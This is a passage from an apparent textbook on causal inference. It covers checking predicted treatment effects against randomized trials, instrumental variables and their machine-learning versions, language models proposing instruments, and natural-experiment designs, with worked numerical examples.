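A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered without it, so nobody can check a predicted effect on one person. A randomized trial can check the predictions for groups, by comparing outcomes between the two arms among people with similar predicted effects. This works for any model that was not trained on the outcomes of the people used in the check. A developer with only one trial can split its data into ten parts and predict the effects in each part with a model trained on the other nine.

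### Calibration of predicted effects

Suppose a fair coin assigned 12,000 people in a trial to treatment or no treatment. The developer sorts them by predicted effect into three equal bins, and each bin has 2,000 people in each arm.

| Bin | Average predicted effect | Successes without treatment | Successes with treatment | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 points | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) | 10 points |
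| Middle | 6 points | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,120 of 2,000 (56%) | 6 points |
| Low | 0 points | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 840 of 2,000 (42%) | 2 points |

The model puts the bins in the right order but exaggerates the differences between them. Its predictions span 12 points and the measured effects span 8, so the calibration slope is 8/12, or 0.67. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope of 0 means they contain no information about who benefits more. Each measured effect has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which gives the slope a standard error of about 0.18. The trial is strong evidence that the ranking is informative, but it does not quite rule out a slope of 1.

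This kind of exaggeration also occurs in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed two trials at community colleges in New York that sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. A causal forest's predictions of who would respond most had calibration slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, even though the trials included more than 65,000 student records.

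Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, define an overall measure of such errors. Let γ(δ) be the true average effect among people whose predicted effect is δ. The calibration error is then

E[(γ(τ̂(X)) − τ̂(X))²].

The gaps in the table are 2, 0 and 2 points, so the average squared gap is about 2.7. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce an average of about 2.4, so the raw figure mostly measures noise in the trial. Xu and Yadlowsky correct for this by comparing each person's result with the average of the other people in the bin, which stops the same noise from counting twice. A correction of this kind reduces the table's squared error to about 0.2.

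More bins would reveal finer errors, but each bin would be noisier. Xu and Yadlowsky also advise against testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, because almost no model is, and a small trial will often miss the error. The developer should instead choose the largest error that would be acceptable in use, and test whether the trial rules out anything larger.

Good calibration is not enough to make a model useful. A model that predicts 6 points for everyone in this trial is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose whom to treat.

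### Uplift curves and the value of decisions

An uplift curve measures the benefit of treating people in the order that the model recommends. If treatment is available for only a third of the people in the table, giving it to the high bin produces 10 × 1/3, or 3.3, extra successes per 100 people in the population. Choosing a third at random would produce 2. Adding the middle bin raises the total to 5.3, compared with 4 for a random two thirds. Treating everyone produces 6, regardless of the order.

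The curve plots these gains against the share of people treated, and random selection gives a straight line. The Qini coefficient is the area between the curve and the line, about 0.9 successes per 100 people in this example. It averages over every possible budget, so a model can have a high Qini coefficient and still do badly at the budget an organization has.

If treatment is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by more than some threshold, the developer can score the model's decisions directly. Suppose the threshold is 4 points. The model recommends treating the high and middle bins, for a net gain of (10 − 4)/3 + (6 − 4)/3, or 2.7 successes per 100 people, compared with 2 for treating everyone. For rules that don't follow the bins, the inverse-propensity and doubly robust methods can be used to estimate the net gain from trial data.

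### Why ordinary accuracy scores barely register effects

Developers often score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure). If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

E[(Y − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is chance, which no model can remove, and the second is the model's error. If a model forecasts the untreated arm perfectly but ignores a treatment effect of size d, its forecasts in the treated arm are wrong by d, which adds d² to that arm's expected score. Missing an effect of 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the treated arm's score and 0.00125 to the average over both arms. Chance contributes about 0.25 if roughly half the people succeed.

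Another model might forecast 4 percentage points too high in both arms. The errors cancel when the developer subtracts one forecast from the other, so the predicted effect is right, but they add 0.04², or 0.0016, to the model's Brier score. A developer who chose between the two models by Brier score would pick the one that predicts no effect.

The R-loss, which the R-learner minimizes in training, avoids this problem when used as a score on held-out trial data. Every model under comparison uses the same outcome forecast m̂, so none gains an advantage from predicting the baseline well. If everyone has the same probability e of treatment, the expected loss is

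noise + e(1 − e) · E[(τ̂(X) − τ(X))²].

The noise term is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest expected loss has the most accurate predicted effects. But the differences in loss are tiny. When a fair coin assigns the treatment, missing a 5-point effect adds only 0.05²/4, or about 0.0006, to a loss that is mostly noise.

### Sample sizes and baselines

With n people in each arm, the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the trial must be large enough for the effect d to equal about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives roughly

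n = 16p(1 − p)/d² per arm.

For an effect of 5 points and a success rate near 50%, this is 16 × 0.25/0.0025, or 1,600 people per arm.

Detecting a difference in effects between subgroups takes many more people than detecting an average effect of the same size. If the developer splits the trial in half, the estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the estimate from the whole trial. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a 5-point difference between the halves therefore takes four times as many people, or 6,400 per arm, and detecting a 2.5-point difference takes 25,600. Researchers usually choose a trial's size to detect the average effect, so most trials are too small to check a model's predictions about who benefits more.

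A model that predicts effects should at least beat a prediction of no effect. It should also beat predicting the average effect for everyone, which is harder. Suppose the measured effects in the table are the true effects for everyone in each bin. Predicting no effect then adds about 0.0012 to the R-loss, predicting 6 points for everyone adds 0.00027, and the model adds 0.00007. The model beats the average by only 0.0002, and with 12,000 people the standard error of that difference is also about 0.0002. The trial therefore can't show that the model's predictions are more accurate than predicting 6 points for everyone, although it clearly shows that the model's ranking is informative.

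Because of noise in the trial, even perfect predictions would typically differ from the measured effects in the table by about 1.6 points per bin. If a model matches many measured effects much more closely than that, it probably had access to the results.

### Good decisions without accurate effects

In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue that a developer who only needs good decisions can tolerate large errors in the predicted effects. A decision depends on whether the effect is above some threshold, or on which person or action comes first in a ranking. They measure a decision rule by its regret, the difference between the average outcome under the best possible choices and under the rule's choices.

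The table can illustrate how a model with lower error can lead to worse decisions, again taking the measured effects as true. The model predicts effects of 12, 6 and 0 points, with a mean squared error of 2.7. A rival predicts 10, 3.5 and 2 points, with a lower error of 2.1. But if treatment is worthwhile only when its effect exceeds 4 points, following the rival's predictions would wrongly leave the middle bin untreated, and the net gain would be 2 successes per 100 people instead of 2.7.

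A biased estimate can therefore be harmless if it stays on the correct side of the threshold, and the bias can even help if it pushes the estimate further in the right direction. Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude that a large set of confounded records may support better decisions than a small trial, because the trial's estimates are noisier. They also argue that a model that predicts outcomes, with no information about the action, may be good enough. This is most likely to work if outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to predict than effects, and the organization only needs a ranking.

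Their example uses data from the advertising company Criteo, which showed advertisements to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. They trained a causal tree to predict the effect of the advertisements on conversions, such as purchases. They also trained an ordinary decision tree on only the users who saw no advertisement, to predict who would convert anyway. When they ranked users in a held-out fifth of the data, the ordinary tree did at least as well as the causal tree, despite training on less than a sixth as many users. People who were likely to convert anyway also tended to respond more to the advertisements, and the ordinary tree could identify them more reliably.

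The New York reminders show how the same approach can fail. A college might reasonably send reminders to the students who seem least likely to apply, since they have the most room to improve. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 trial to estimate what would happen if the college could remind only half the students:

| Who receives reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Half least likely to apply | Less than 33% |
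| Random half | 50% |
| Half with the largest effects, according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Half with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | 75% |

The first rule, which prioritized the students least likely to apply, did worse than choosing students at random. Those students mostly ignored the reminders, which worked best on students already close to applying. Reversing the ranking worked well. Both orders were plausible beforehand, and only the experiment showed which was right.

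The best rule in the table used a prediction of who would apply without a reminder, plus one number from the trial for the strength of the reminders. It assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same amount. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022, revised December 2026) explains why such a simple rule can do well. If a treatment multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount, its effect is largest for people whose outcome is most uncertain. For example, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises a 10% chance by 5.5 percentage points, a 20% chance by 9.2 and a 44% chance by 12.4, but a 95% chance by only 1.9.

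This pattern also explains why predicted outcomes can rank people better than predicted effects. The people with chances of 10% and 20% differ by 10 points in outcome but by only 3.7 in effect. If each estimate has random errors of about 3 points, ranking by effects puts them in the wrong order 19% of the time, compared with 1% for ranking by outcomes. Ranking by outcomes fails when some people are above the peak, because it then puts people who would succeed anyway ahead of those who need the treatment.

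Fernández-Loría and colleagues found both results in the Criteo data, using visits to the advertiser's site as the outcome. For a campaign aimed at the top 1% of users, choosing those most likely to visit anyway gained 0.29 visits per 1,000 users in the population. Choosing those with the largest estimated effects gained about 1.7, after training on a million users who saw the advertisements. For a campaign aimed at half of all users, the effect estimates brought no detectable gain, even after training on 8.3 million such users. The evidence for non-causal scores therefore depends on the share of users targeted, even within one dataset.

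*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that, in data from five trials, choosing people by estimated effects produced more total benefit than choosing those at highest risk. This was generally true even when the estimates were confounded, though in one dataset the advantage disappeared as the confounding grew. Fernández-Loría and Provost are right that good decisions don't require accurate effect estimates, but an organization still needs randomized data to find out whether its score ranks people correctly. They recommend randomized experiments themselves, including for rules based on non-causal models.

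### Choosing among several actions

A risk score is less useful when there are several possible actions, because it doesn't show which one would help. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues study a simple model of this problem. Suppose students pass only if they have enough time to study and know the necessary mathematics. A quarter lack the time and a quarter lack the mathematics, independently of each other. Out of 100 students, about 44 will fail: 19 lack only time, 19 lack only mathematics and 6 lack both.

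A perfect forecast identifies all 44 students who will fail. If the college tutors them in mathematics, 19 pass and the other 25 still fail for lack of time. A mathematics test predicts failure less well, because it misses the students who lack only time. But it identifies the 25 students who need tutoring, including the 19 who pass with it, so the college gets the same result for little more than half the cost. Liu and colleagues prove that, within their model with yes-or-no variables, predicting the outcome is the best guide to action only if a single action is decisive.

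### Trials that randomize the advice

A model often gives advice to a doctor, judge or college adviser, who makes the final decision. Researchers can then randomize who receives the advice and leave the decision-makers free to ignore it. Such a trial measures the model's benefit in use, including how people respond to it, without forcing anyone to take an action at random. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example that tested whether risk scores changed pre-trial decisions in American courts.

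These trials need to be large because advice often changes few decisions. If it changes 20% of them, and each change raises the chance of success by 10 points, the average outcome improves by only 2 points. At a 50% success rate, detecting that improvement takes about 10,000 people per arm. The trials also can't show whether a small effect means the advice was poor or people ignored good advice.

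*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the six-year results of a large trial of a whole programme built around such advice. In 2016, eleven American public universities randomly assigned more than 10,000 students to ordinary or intensive advising. The students had low incomes or were the first in their families to attend college. Those in the intensive programme had a dedicated adviser, who usually looked after no more than 150 students. The adviser helped them plan their degrees and contacted them when an automated system or a regular review identified a problem.

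At Georgia State University, which led the project, 68% of the students assigned to the programme graduated within six years, compared with 61% of the others (p = 0.018). The analysis compared 964 students by assignment, whether or not they used the extra advising. Across all 11 universities, with 10,037 students, the graduation rate was 70% in both groups.

One reason to think the Georgia State result is real is that the university was the only one to continue the programme for all six years. The others stopped after three. But its trial had fewer than 500 students per arm, and the sample-size formula gives about 740 per arm to detect an effect of 7 points. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, the chance of a p-value this low at one or more of the 11 universities would be about 18%. The true effect at Georgia State may therefore be smaller than 7 points.

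Even if the effect is real, the predictions may not have contributed to it, because the treated students also got more attention from advisers who had fewer students. Only five advisers worked with the treatment group during the study, so their individual skill could also have contributed. To isolate the effect of the automated alerts, a trial would have to give both groups the same kind of advising and show the alerts to only one group's advisers.

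The trial also did not randomize what advisers did for each student. Schechtman and colleagues studied records of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State, in which advisers logged actions such as recommending a schedule or sending a student to career counselling. For five of the 20 types of action, advisers' choices were related to students' later results even among students with similar administrative records. These five made up 67% of all actions, which suggests that advisers may often have used information the algorithm lacked, such as a student's health or money problems.

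Some of the actions were associated with worse results. For example, students whom advisers told to make an appointment were less likely to get high grades that term. This is more likely because advisers gave the advice to students who were already in trouble than because the advice was harmful. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records like these cannot establish whether the advisers chose well. Finding out which actions help would require randomizing the actions as well, for instance by choosing at random between two that the adviser considers equally suitable.

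## How do instrumental variables stand in for randomization?

Even when nobody has randomized an action, something random, called an instrument, may have influenced who received it. Economists began developing methods that use instruments in the 1920s. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) relates this to what economists studied, which was people and firms who choose their own treatments, whereas statisticians started with plots of land, to which an experimenter can assign fertilizers. Most treatments depend on both choice and chance, and an instrument isolates the part due to chance.

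Suppose the hospital in the earlier example has two doctors, Dr Ames and Dr Boyd, and a coin flip decides which of them sees each patient. Each doctor then decides whether to treat the patient. Dr Ames treats 90% of her severe patients and 30% of her mild ones, while Dr Boyd treats 70% and 10%. Together they treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so the hospital's records look the same as before, with recovery 12 points lower among the treated. Nobody records severity, so an analyst can't adjust for it.

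### The two-doctor estimate

The analyst can compare the doctors instead of the treatments.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Boyd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Patients who recover | 65.5% | 62.5% | 3 points |

The coin flip makes the two groups of patients alike. If the doctors differ only in whom they treat, the 3-point gap in recovery must come from the 20% of patients who get the treatment from Dr Ames but would not get it from Dr Boyd. A gain of 3 points overall means an average gain of 15 points among those patients. Writing Z = 1 for Dr Ames's patients and Z = 0 for Dr Boyd's, the estimate is

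The instrumental variable estimate divides the difference in average outcome Y between the Z = 1 and Z = 0 groups by the difference in average action A between the same groups. Here, (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]) = 3/20 = 0.15, or 15 points.

This is also the true average effect over all 1,000 patients, but only because the doctors disagree equally often about severe and mild cases. Suppose instead that both treat 20% of mild patients and still differ over the severe ones. Dr Ames then treats 55% of her patients and Dr Boyd treats 45% of his. Including untreated patients, 65% of hers recover and 63% of his. Dividing the 2-point difference in recovery by the 10-point difference in treatment gives an effect of 20 points, which is the effect on severe patients, while the average effect over all patients is still 15 points.

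The ratio therefore measures the effect only among compliers, the people whose treatment depends on the instrument. It contains no information about patients whom both doctors would treat, or whom neither would. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) proved this result and named the quantity the local average treatment effect.

An analyst can describe compliers as a group but can't identify them individually, which is a common objection. For example, the analyst can't tell which of Dr Boyd's untreated patients Dr Ames would have treated. But if half the patients are over 65, and the doctors' treatment rates differ by 30 percentage points among them and by 10 points among the rest, then three quarters of the compliers are over 65. How much it matters that the estimate covers only compliers depends on the decision. The local effect is the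 right number for a hospital that wants Dr Boyd to treat as many patients as Dr Ames does, but it could mislead a hospital considering treating everyone.

### The four conditions

A(1) is the treatment a patient would get from Dr Ames, and A(0) is the treatment the same patient would get from Dr Boyd. If four conditions hold, the ratio equals the average effect among compliers.

| Condition | Exact statement | Can data test it? |
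|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The treatment rate differs between Z = 1 and Z = 0 | Yes |
| Independence | Z is independent of Y(1), Y(0), A(1) and A(0) | Partly, by comparing recorded features; randomizing Z guarantees it |
| Exclusion | Z affects Y only through A | No |
| Monotonicity | A(1) ≥ A(0) for every patient | Not on its own |

Exclusion is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose Dr Ames also follows up her patients more carefully, which raises recovery by 1 point whether or not she treats them. The gap in recovery becomes 4 points, and the estimate rises from 15 to 20 points. In general, the error is the instrument's direct effect divided by the difference in treatment rates. If the doctors' treatment rates differed by only 2 points, the same follow-up would add 50 points to the estimate. Flipping a coin to choose the doctor does not prevent this error, and Imbens and Angrist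 warn that randomly assigning an instrument does not guarantee exclusion.

Monotonicity means that Dr Ames would treat every patient whom Dr Boyd would treat. Imbens and Angrist doubt that it holds in a very similar case, in which two officials screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one official accepts more people overall, the other will probably accept some whom the first rejects, because they weigh several criteria differently. Suppose Dr Ames treats 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, while Dr Boyd treats 50% and 30%. Their overall treatment rates are then 50% and 40%, and their patients' recovery rates are 64.5% and 61.5%. Dividing the 3-point difference in recovery by the 10-point difference in treatment gives an estimated effect of 30 points, although the treatment raises recovery by only 20 points among severe patients and 10 among mild ones. The estimate is too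 high because the mild patients whom only Dr Boyd treats are defiers, meaning that the instrument moves them in the opposite direction. They reduce the difference in treatment proportionally more than the difference in recovery.

Data can sometimes expose this, because the conditions together have a testable implication. *Testing Local Average Treatment Effect Assumptions* (Mourifié and Wan, 2014) derives it. If Dr Ames treats everyone whom Dr Boyd would treat, any patient she leaves untreated would go untreated with him too. The share of patients who go untreated and recover therefore can't be higher under Dr Ames. In the example with defiers it is 37.5% under her and 35.5% under him, so a large enough sample would reveal the problem. But the careful follow-up passes this test, despite adding 5 points to the estimate. *Defying the LATE?* (de Chaisemartin, 2013) shows that a weaker condition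 than monotonicity is enough. If some of the compliers match the defiers in number and average effect, the two groups cancel out, and the ratio is the average effect among the remaining compliers.

Valid instruments also need a lot of data. With 500 patients per doctor, the estimate of 15 points has a standard error of about 16 points. A trial that randomized the treatment itself among the same 1,000 patients would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the two-doctor comparison would need roughly 27,000 patients to match it.

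The problem is worse with a weak instrument, which barely shifts the action. If the doctors' treatment rates differed by 2 points, chance could easily make the measured difference zero or negative, and the ratio could take almost any value. Researchers check for weakness with the F-statistic from regressing the action on the instrument, and usually want it to exceed 10. With one instrument, the F-statistic is the square of a ratio, the estimated difference in treatment rates divided by its standard error. It is about 42 for the two doctors, so an instrument can pass the check easily and still give an estimate too imprecise to use.

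### Encouragement designs

Researchers can also create an instrument. In an encouragement design, they randomize an offer, reminder or recommendation and let people decide whether to act on it. This suits actions that nobody can force people to take, and the same analysis applies to a medical trial in which some patients don't take the drug they were offered. Imbens traces the idea of encouragement designs in statistics to Marvin Zelen's work from 1979 onwards.

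Suppose the hospital offers the treatment to a random half of its patients, and nobody else can get it. Among those with an offer, 80% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones accept, or 60% overall. The offer raises recovery by 10 points. Dividing this by the 60% who accept gives an effect of 16.7 points for those patients. Comparing patients who accepted with those who declined would instead make the treatment appear to lower recovery by 4 points, because severe patients accept more often.

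There are no defiers in this design, since patients without an offer can't get the treatment. Exclusion still has to hold, so an offer must not change the outcomes of patients who decline it. A reminder to take a drug would violate exclusion if it also prompted people to see their doctor. The division is unnecessary for some decisions. A hospital that can only offer the treatment needs to know the effect of offering it, which is 10 points. The randomized comparison measures this effect without assuming exclusion or monotonicity.

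Athey and colleagues describe a similar design for chatbots. A developer randomly gives some users a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that encourages friendliness, and uses it as an instrument for the friendliness of the replies. The prompt raises friendliness on average, though not in every reply. If the prompt also makes replies longer or less accurate, exclusion fails, and the estimate attributes the effects of those changes to friendliness.

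### Two-stage least squares

Two-stage least squares extends the ratio to several instruments, to recorded features, and to actions that vary in amount, such as a dose or a price. The analyst first regresses the action on the instruments, then regresses the outcome on the predicted action. For the two doctors, the first regression predicts a treatment probability of 0.6 or 0.4. The second fits a line through the recovery rates at those probabilities, 65.5% and 62.5%, and its slope is again 3/20. The predicted probabilities vary only with the coin flip, so severity can't confound them.

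Two-stage least squares assumes that the relationships are linear and that the action has the same effect on everyone. *Double Robustness for Complier Parameters and a Semiparametric Test for Complier Characteristics* (2019) notes that if effects vary, adding recorded features can reweight the groups, so the method no longer gives the average effect among compliers. For example, suppose the doctors' treatment rates differ by 20 points for severe patients and by 10 points for mild ones. The average effect among compliers is 16.7 points. If severity is recorded and the first regression lets the difference between doctors vary with it, two-stage least squares gives 18 points, because it weights each group by the square of that difference.

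Replacing both regressions with neural networks and feeding the first network's predicted action into the second fails when effects are nonlinear, because the average effect of several doses differs from the effect of the average dose. Suppose a drug does nothing at 20 mg and raises recovery by 20 points at 60 mg. Three clinics receive patients at random but prescribe differently.

| | Share taking 20 mg | Share taking 60 mg | Average dose | Average gain |
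|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 75% | 25% | 30 mg | 5 points |
| Clinic 2 | 50% | 50% | 40 mg | 10 points |
| Clinic 3 | 25% | 75% | 50 mg | 15 points |

A model given only the average doses will predict that 40 mg raises recovery by 10 points. No patient took 40 mg, and the drug may do nothing below 60 mg. More data would not correct the error. An analyst who uses the share of patients on each dose can correctly estimate the effect of the doses patients took. Moving a quarter of the patients from 20 mg to 60 mg adds 5 points to the recovery rate, so the effect of taking 60 mg instead of 20 mg is 20 points.

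Replacing the action with predictions from a nonlinear first stage can bias the estimated effect, even when the second stage is linear. Econometricians call this mistake the "forbidden regression". *Instrumental Variable Estimation for Compositional Treatments* (2021) explains that the errors of a linear regression are uncorrelated with its predictions by construction, even if the true relationship is curved. A nonlinear model has this property only if it is correct. *Mostly Harmless Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using the machine-learning prediction as the instrument in a linear analysis instead.

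### Machine-learning versions

Deep IV, which Hartford, Lewis and colleagues introduced in *Deep IV* (2017), avoids the dose problem by predicting the whole distribution of the action. In the first stage, a neural network learns F(a | x, z), the probability of each action given the features and the instrument. In the second stage, another network h learns the outcome of each action by minimizing

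Σ [ Yᵢ − ∫ h(a, Xᵢ) dF̂(a | Xᵢ, Zᵢ) ]².

The integral averages the network's predictions over all the actions the case might have received. For Clinic 2, the average is half of h(20) plus half of h(60).

Developers can tune each stage on held-out data, which also protects against weak instruments. If the first-stage network memorized its training data, it would assign all the probability to the action each person received, and the second stage would then be ordinary prediction, with all its confounding. Such a network does badly on held-out data, so the developer would reject it. But Hartford and colleagues caution that the held-out loss only ranks models and does not measure how far any of them is from the truth.

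The Deep IV paper tested its method on simulated airline sales, where unobserved conferences raised both prices and demand, and fuel costs served as the instrument. With 20,000 records and images in place of customer types, Deep IV's mean squared error was 0.32. The same network trained on simulated randomized prices reached 0.20, so the instrument did not fully replace the experiment. The paper also applied the method to more than 20 million records from Bing, using the search engine's past randomized experiments as instruments. Ordinary regression suggested that moving an advertisement from first to second place would cut its click rate by 70%, while Deep IV estimated 12%. An advertisement often comes first because users are already looking for that company, which explains the large regression estimate. The true figure is unknown, though the results broadly agreed with an earlier study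 that built its instruments by hand.

Kernel methods avoid modeling a full distribution. In the clinic example, the outcome is linear in two features of the action, whether a patient takes 20 mg and whether the patient takes 60 mg, so predicting those features is enough. *Kernel Instrumental Variable Regression* (Singh, Sahani and Gretton, 2019) does this with an infinite set of features, which a kernel (a measure of similarity between cases) handles implicitly. Both stages are then penalized linear regressions with exact solutions. The stages can use separate datasets, one with the instrument and the action and the other with the instrument and the outcome.

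Adversarial moment methods skip the first stage. If h is right, its errors average zero at every value of the instrument, so E[f(Z)(Y − h(A))] = 0 for any function f. One model proposes h, and a second, the critic, looks for the f that most clearly violates this equation. Suppose the first model proposes the hospital's raw recovery rates, 58% with treatment and 70% without. These predictions are on average 2.7 points too low for Dr Ames's patients and 2.7 points too high for Dr Boyd's, so the critic can find an f that violates the equation. Only predictions of 71.5% with treatment and 56.5% without satisfy it for both doctors. The difference between them is the correct 15 points, but each is 1.5 points too high because the method wrongly assumes that everyone benefits equally.

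Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel (2019), in *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis*, use neural networks for both models and penalize large values of f. They found this penalty crucial for training. The critic must also not be too flexible, because if it could choose any function, the simplest version of the method would reduce to ordinary regression of the outcome on the action in a finite dataset.

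These methods generally assume that hidden confounders add to the outcome but don't change the effect of the action. This assumption lets them predict an effect for every case instead of only for compliers, but it may be false. If the two doctors disagree only about severe patients and nobody records severity, Deep IV would also predict a 20-point gain for mild patients.

### Why the general problem is unstable

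The data show the average outcome at each value of the instrument, and the analyst has to infer the outcome of each action from those averages. Very different curves relating action to outcome can produce almost the same averages. Suppose that, at each value of the instrument, doses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. If the true effect rises and falls with the dose, peaking every 21 mg, averaging over the doses makes these swings about 90 times smaller. Detecting them would take about 8,000 times as much data as it would if researchers could set the dose directly.

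A model can fit the averages over actions at each value of the instrument well and still be wrong about the effects of those actions. The main guarantee in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models* (Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) applies to the error in these averages. A guarantee about the effects themselves requires a further assumption about the strength of the instrument.

The usual remedy is to penalize complicated curves, which makes the estimate stable but also makes it depend partly on the penalty. Meunier, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Regression via Kernel Methods is Minimax Optimal*, prove that any method must learn more slowly than ordinary regression does. They also show that if several curves fit the data equally well, the kernel method converges to the one with the smallest penalty. In the clinic example, it would return a smooth estimate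 for 40 mg even though the data contain no information about that dose.

### Past A/B tests as instruments

Large technology companies have run thousands of A/B tests, each of which randomly shifted many aspects of user behaviour at once. Suppose a video site wants to know how watching more funny videos, or more short ones, affects users' satisfaction. A test that promotes funny videos will probably also change how many short ones people watch, so no single test can separate the two effects. *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) combines many tests, using each user's assigned group as the instrument. If the groups are equal in size, two-stage least squares is just a regression of each group's average satisfaction on its average viewing of each kind of video, and companies already record these averages.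 The analyst needs at least as many tests as behaviours, and the tests must change the behaviours in different combinations.

But most tests have tiny effects, and some groups will by chance contain more users who both watch more and are more satisfied, which brings the confounding back. Suppose viewing time has a standard deviation of 1 hour between users and each group has 10,000 users. The group averages then vary by about 0.01 hours through chance alone. If the true effects of the tests also vary by 0.01 hours, half the bias of the observational estimate remains, however many tests the analyst adds. If the effects vary by 0.03 hours, a tenth remains.

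Peysakhovich and Eckles therefore discard tests whose effects on viewing are not clearly larger than chance would produce. To choose the cutoff, they split the users in each group in half and use viewing in one half to predict satisfaction in the other, since the halves share the effect of the test but not the chance mix of users. With ordinary cross-validation of either stage, they would have discarded almost no tests.

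The method was evaluated in simulations based on 798 test groups from Facebook, with seven measures of user behaviour. Plain two-stage least squares reduced the error in the estimated effects by more than 70% compared with observational regression. Discarding weak tests reduced the error further, almost to what an analyst would get if they knew each test's true effect on behaviour. The method helped much less in synthetic data in which effects on different behaviours were unrelated.

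The researchers set the effects on the outcome themselves, so exclusion held by construction. In a real company, a redesign might affect the outcome without changing any of the seven measures, for example by pleasing users directly or making pages load faster. Adding tests won't remove this bias if the direct effects are correlated with the effects on behaviour. Effects that vary between users cause another difficulty. Mogstad, Torgovitsky and Walters show in *The Causal Interpretation of Two-Stage Least Squares with Multiple Instrumental Variables* that monotonicity with several instruments requires people to make their choices in effectively the same way. Monotonicity fails if one user responds only to better recommendations and another only to notifications. Singh and colleagues advise using a few strong instruments instead of many weak ones.

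### Language models that propose instruments

Finding an instrument requires detailed knowledge of how an action comes about, which language models might supply. In *IV Co-Scientist*, Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model proposes instruments and two language-model critics judge independence and exclusion. They tested it with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind the current frontier.

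The stronger models usually recovered established instruments for five well-studied questions, such as the effect of military service on earnings. They could have been recalling the answers, which are in the published literature. A harder test used five questions for which a published instrument has been discredited. One example is rainfall as an instrument for the effect of a country's economy on civil conflict, because rain may affect conflict in other ways. The models proposed the flawed instrument in 21 of 25 attempts. When the researchers deliberately put it on the list, the critics accepted it in 9 of 25. The critics clearly help, but they accept too many known failures to replace an expert's judgement of exclusion.

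Sheth and colleagues then let the system search a database of more than 500 social and economic indicators for new questions and instruments. All the reported instruments passed the usual test of relevance. To test validity indirectly, they checked whether two proposed instruments gave similar estimates of the same effect. The estimates differed about half as much as estimates from random pairs of variables, but for GPT-4o the result was statistically significant at the 5% level on only two of the five questions.

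Agreement between instruments is also an ambiguous sign of validity, because two instruments with the same flaw will agree, while two valid ones can disagree if they have different compliers, as in the doctors example, where the estimates were 15 and 20 points. An economist who reviewed the proposals found the critics' reasoning generally sound, but noted that the accepted instruments were often broader and less debated than the rejected ones, not more valid. A more informative test would be to request instruments for effects that randomized trials have already measured, then compare the resulting estimates with the trial results.

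## What can be learned from natural experiments?

In a natural experiment, rules, timing or chance, rather than a researcher, assign an action almost at random. The two-doctor comparison becomes a natural experiment if the hospital's rota determines which doctor sees each patient. Researchers mostly use four designs.

| Design | What the analyst compares | Key assumption | Check | Cases it covers |
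|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Winners and losers who had the same chance | The draw was fair, and records follow losers as well as winners | Similar features and follow-up in both groups | Applicants for places in short supply |
| Near-random decision-makers | Cases of lenient and strict decision-makers | Assignment ignores the nature of the case | Balance of recorded features | Cases on which decision-makers disagree |
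| Cutoff in a score | Cases just above and just below it | Nothing else changes at the cutoff | No bunching, and no jump in other features | Cases near the cutoff |
| Staggered roll-out | Changes over time in places with and without the action | Both would have changed equally without it | Parallel trends beforehand | Places that adopted the action |

Each design measures an average effect in the group listed in the last column. To test a predictor, an analyst averages its predicted effects over that group and compares the result with the measured effect. To train one, the analyst keeps the cases in which chance played a part and applies the methods for randomized data or instruments. The model extrapolates to all other cases, and the natural experiment can't reveal its errors there.

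Among natural experiments, a lottery is the closest to a randomized trial. Suppose a popular school gives applicants with a sibling there an 80% chance of a place and everyone else a 20% chance. The analyst compares winners with losers within each group, or weights applicants by their known chances, because comparing all winners with all losers would mostly compare siblings with non-siblings. If some winners decline their places, the lottery is an instrument for attending the school, like a randomized offer. The result applies only to families who applied.

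### Decision-makers who differ in leniency

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) lists doctors, bail judges, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers among the experts whose decisions suit this design. The analyst uses each decision-maker's leniency as the instrument. The leniency measure must exclude the decision in the case being analysed. If a judge has only ten cases, releasing one defendant raises her measured release rate by 10 percentage points, which brings back the confounding. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator that leaves the case out and avoids similar biases from control variables.

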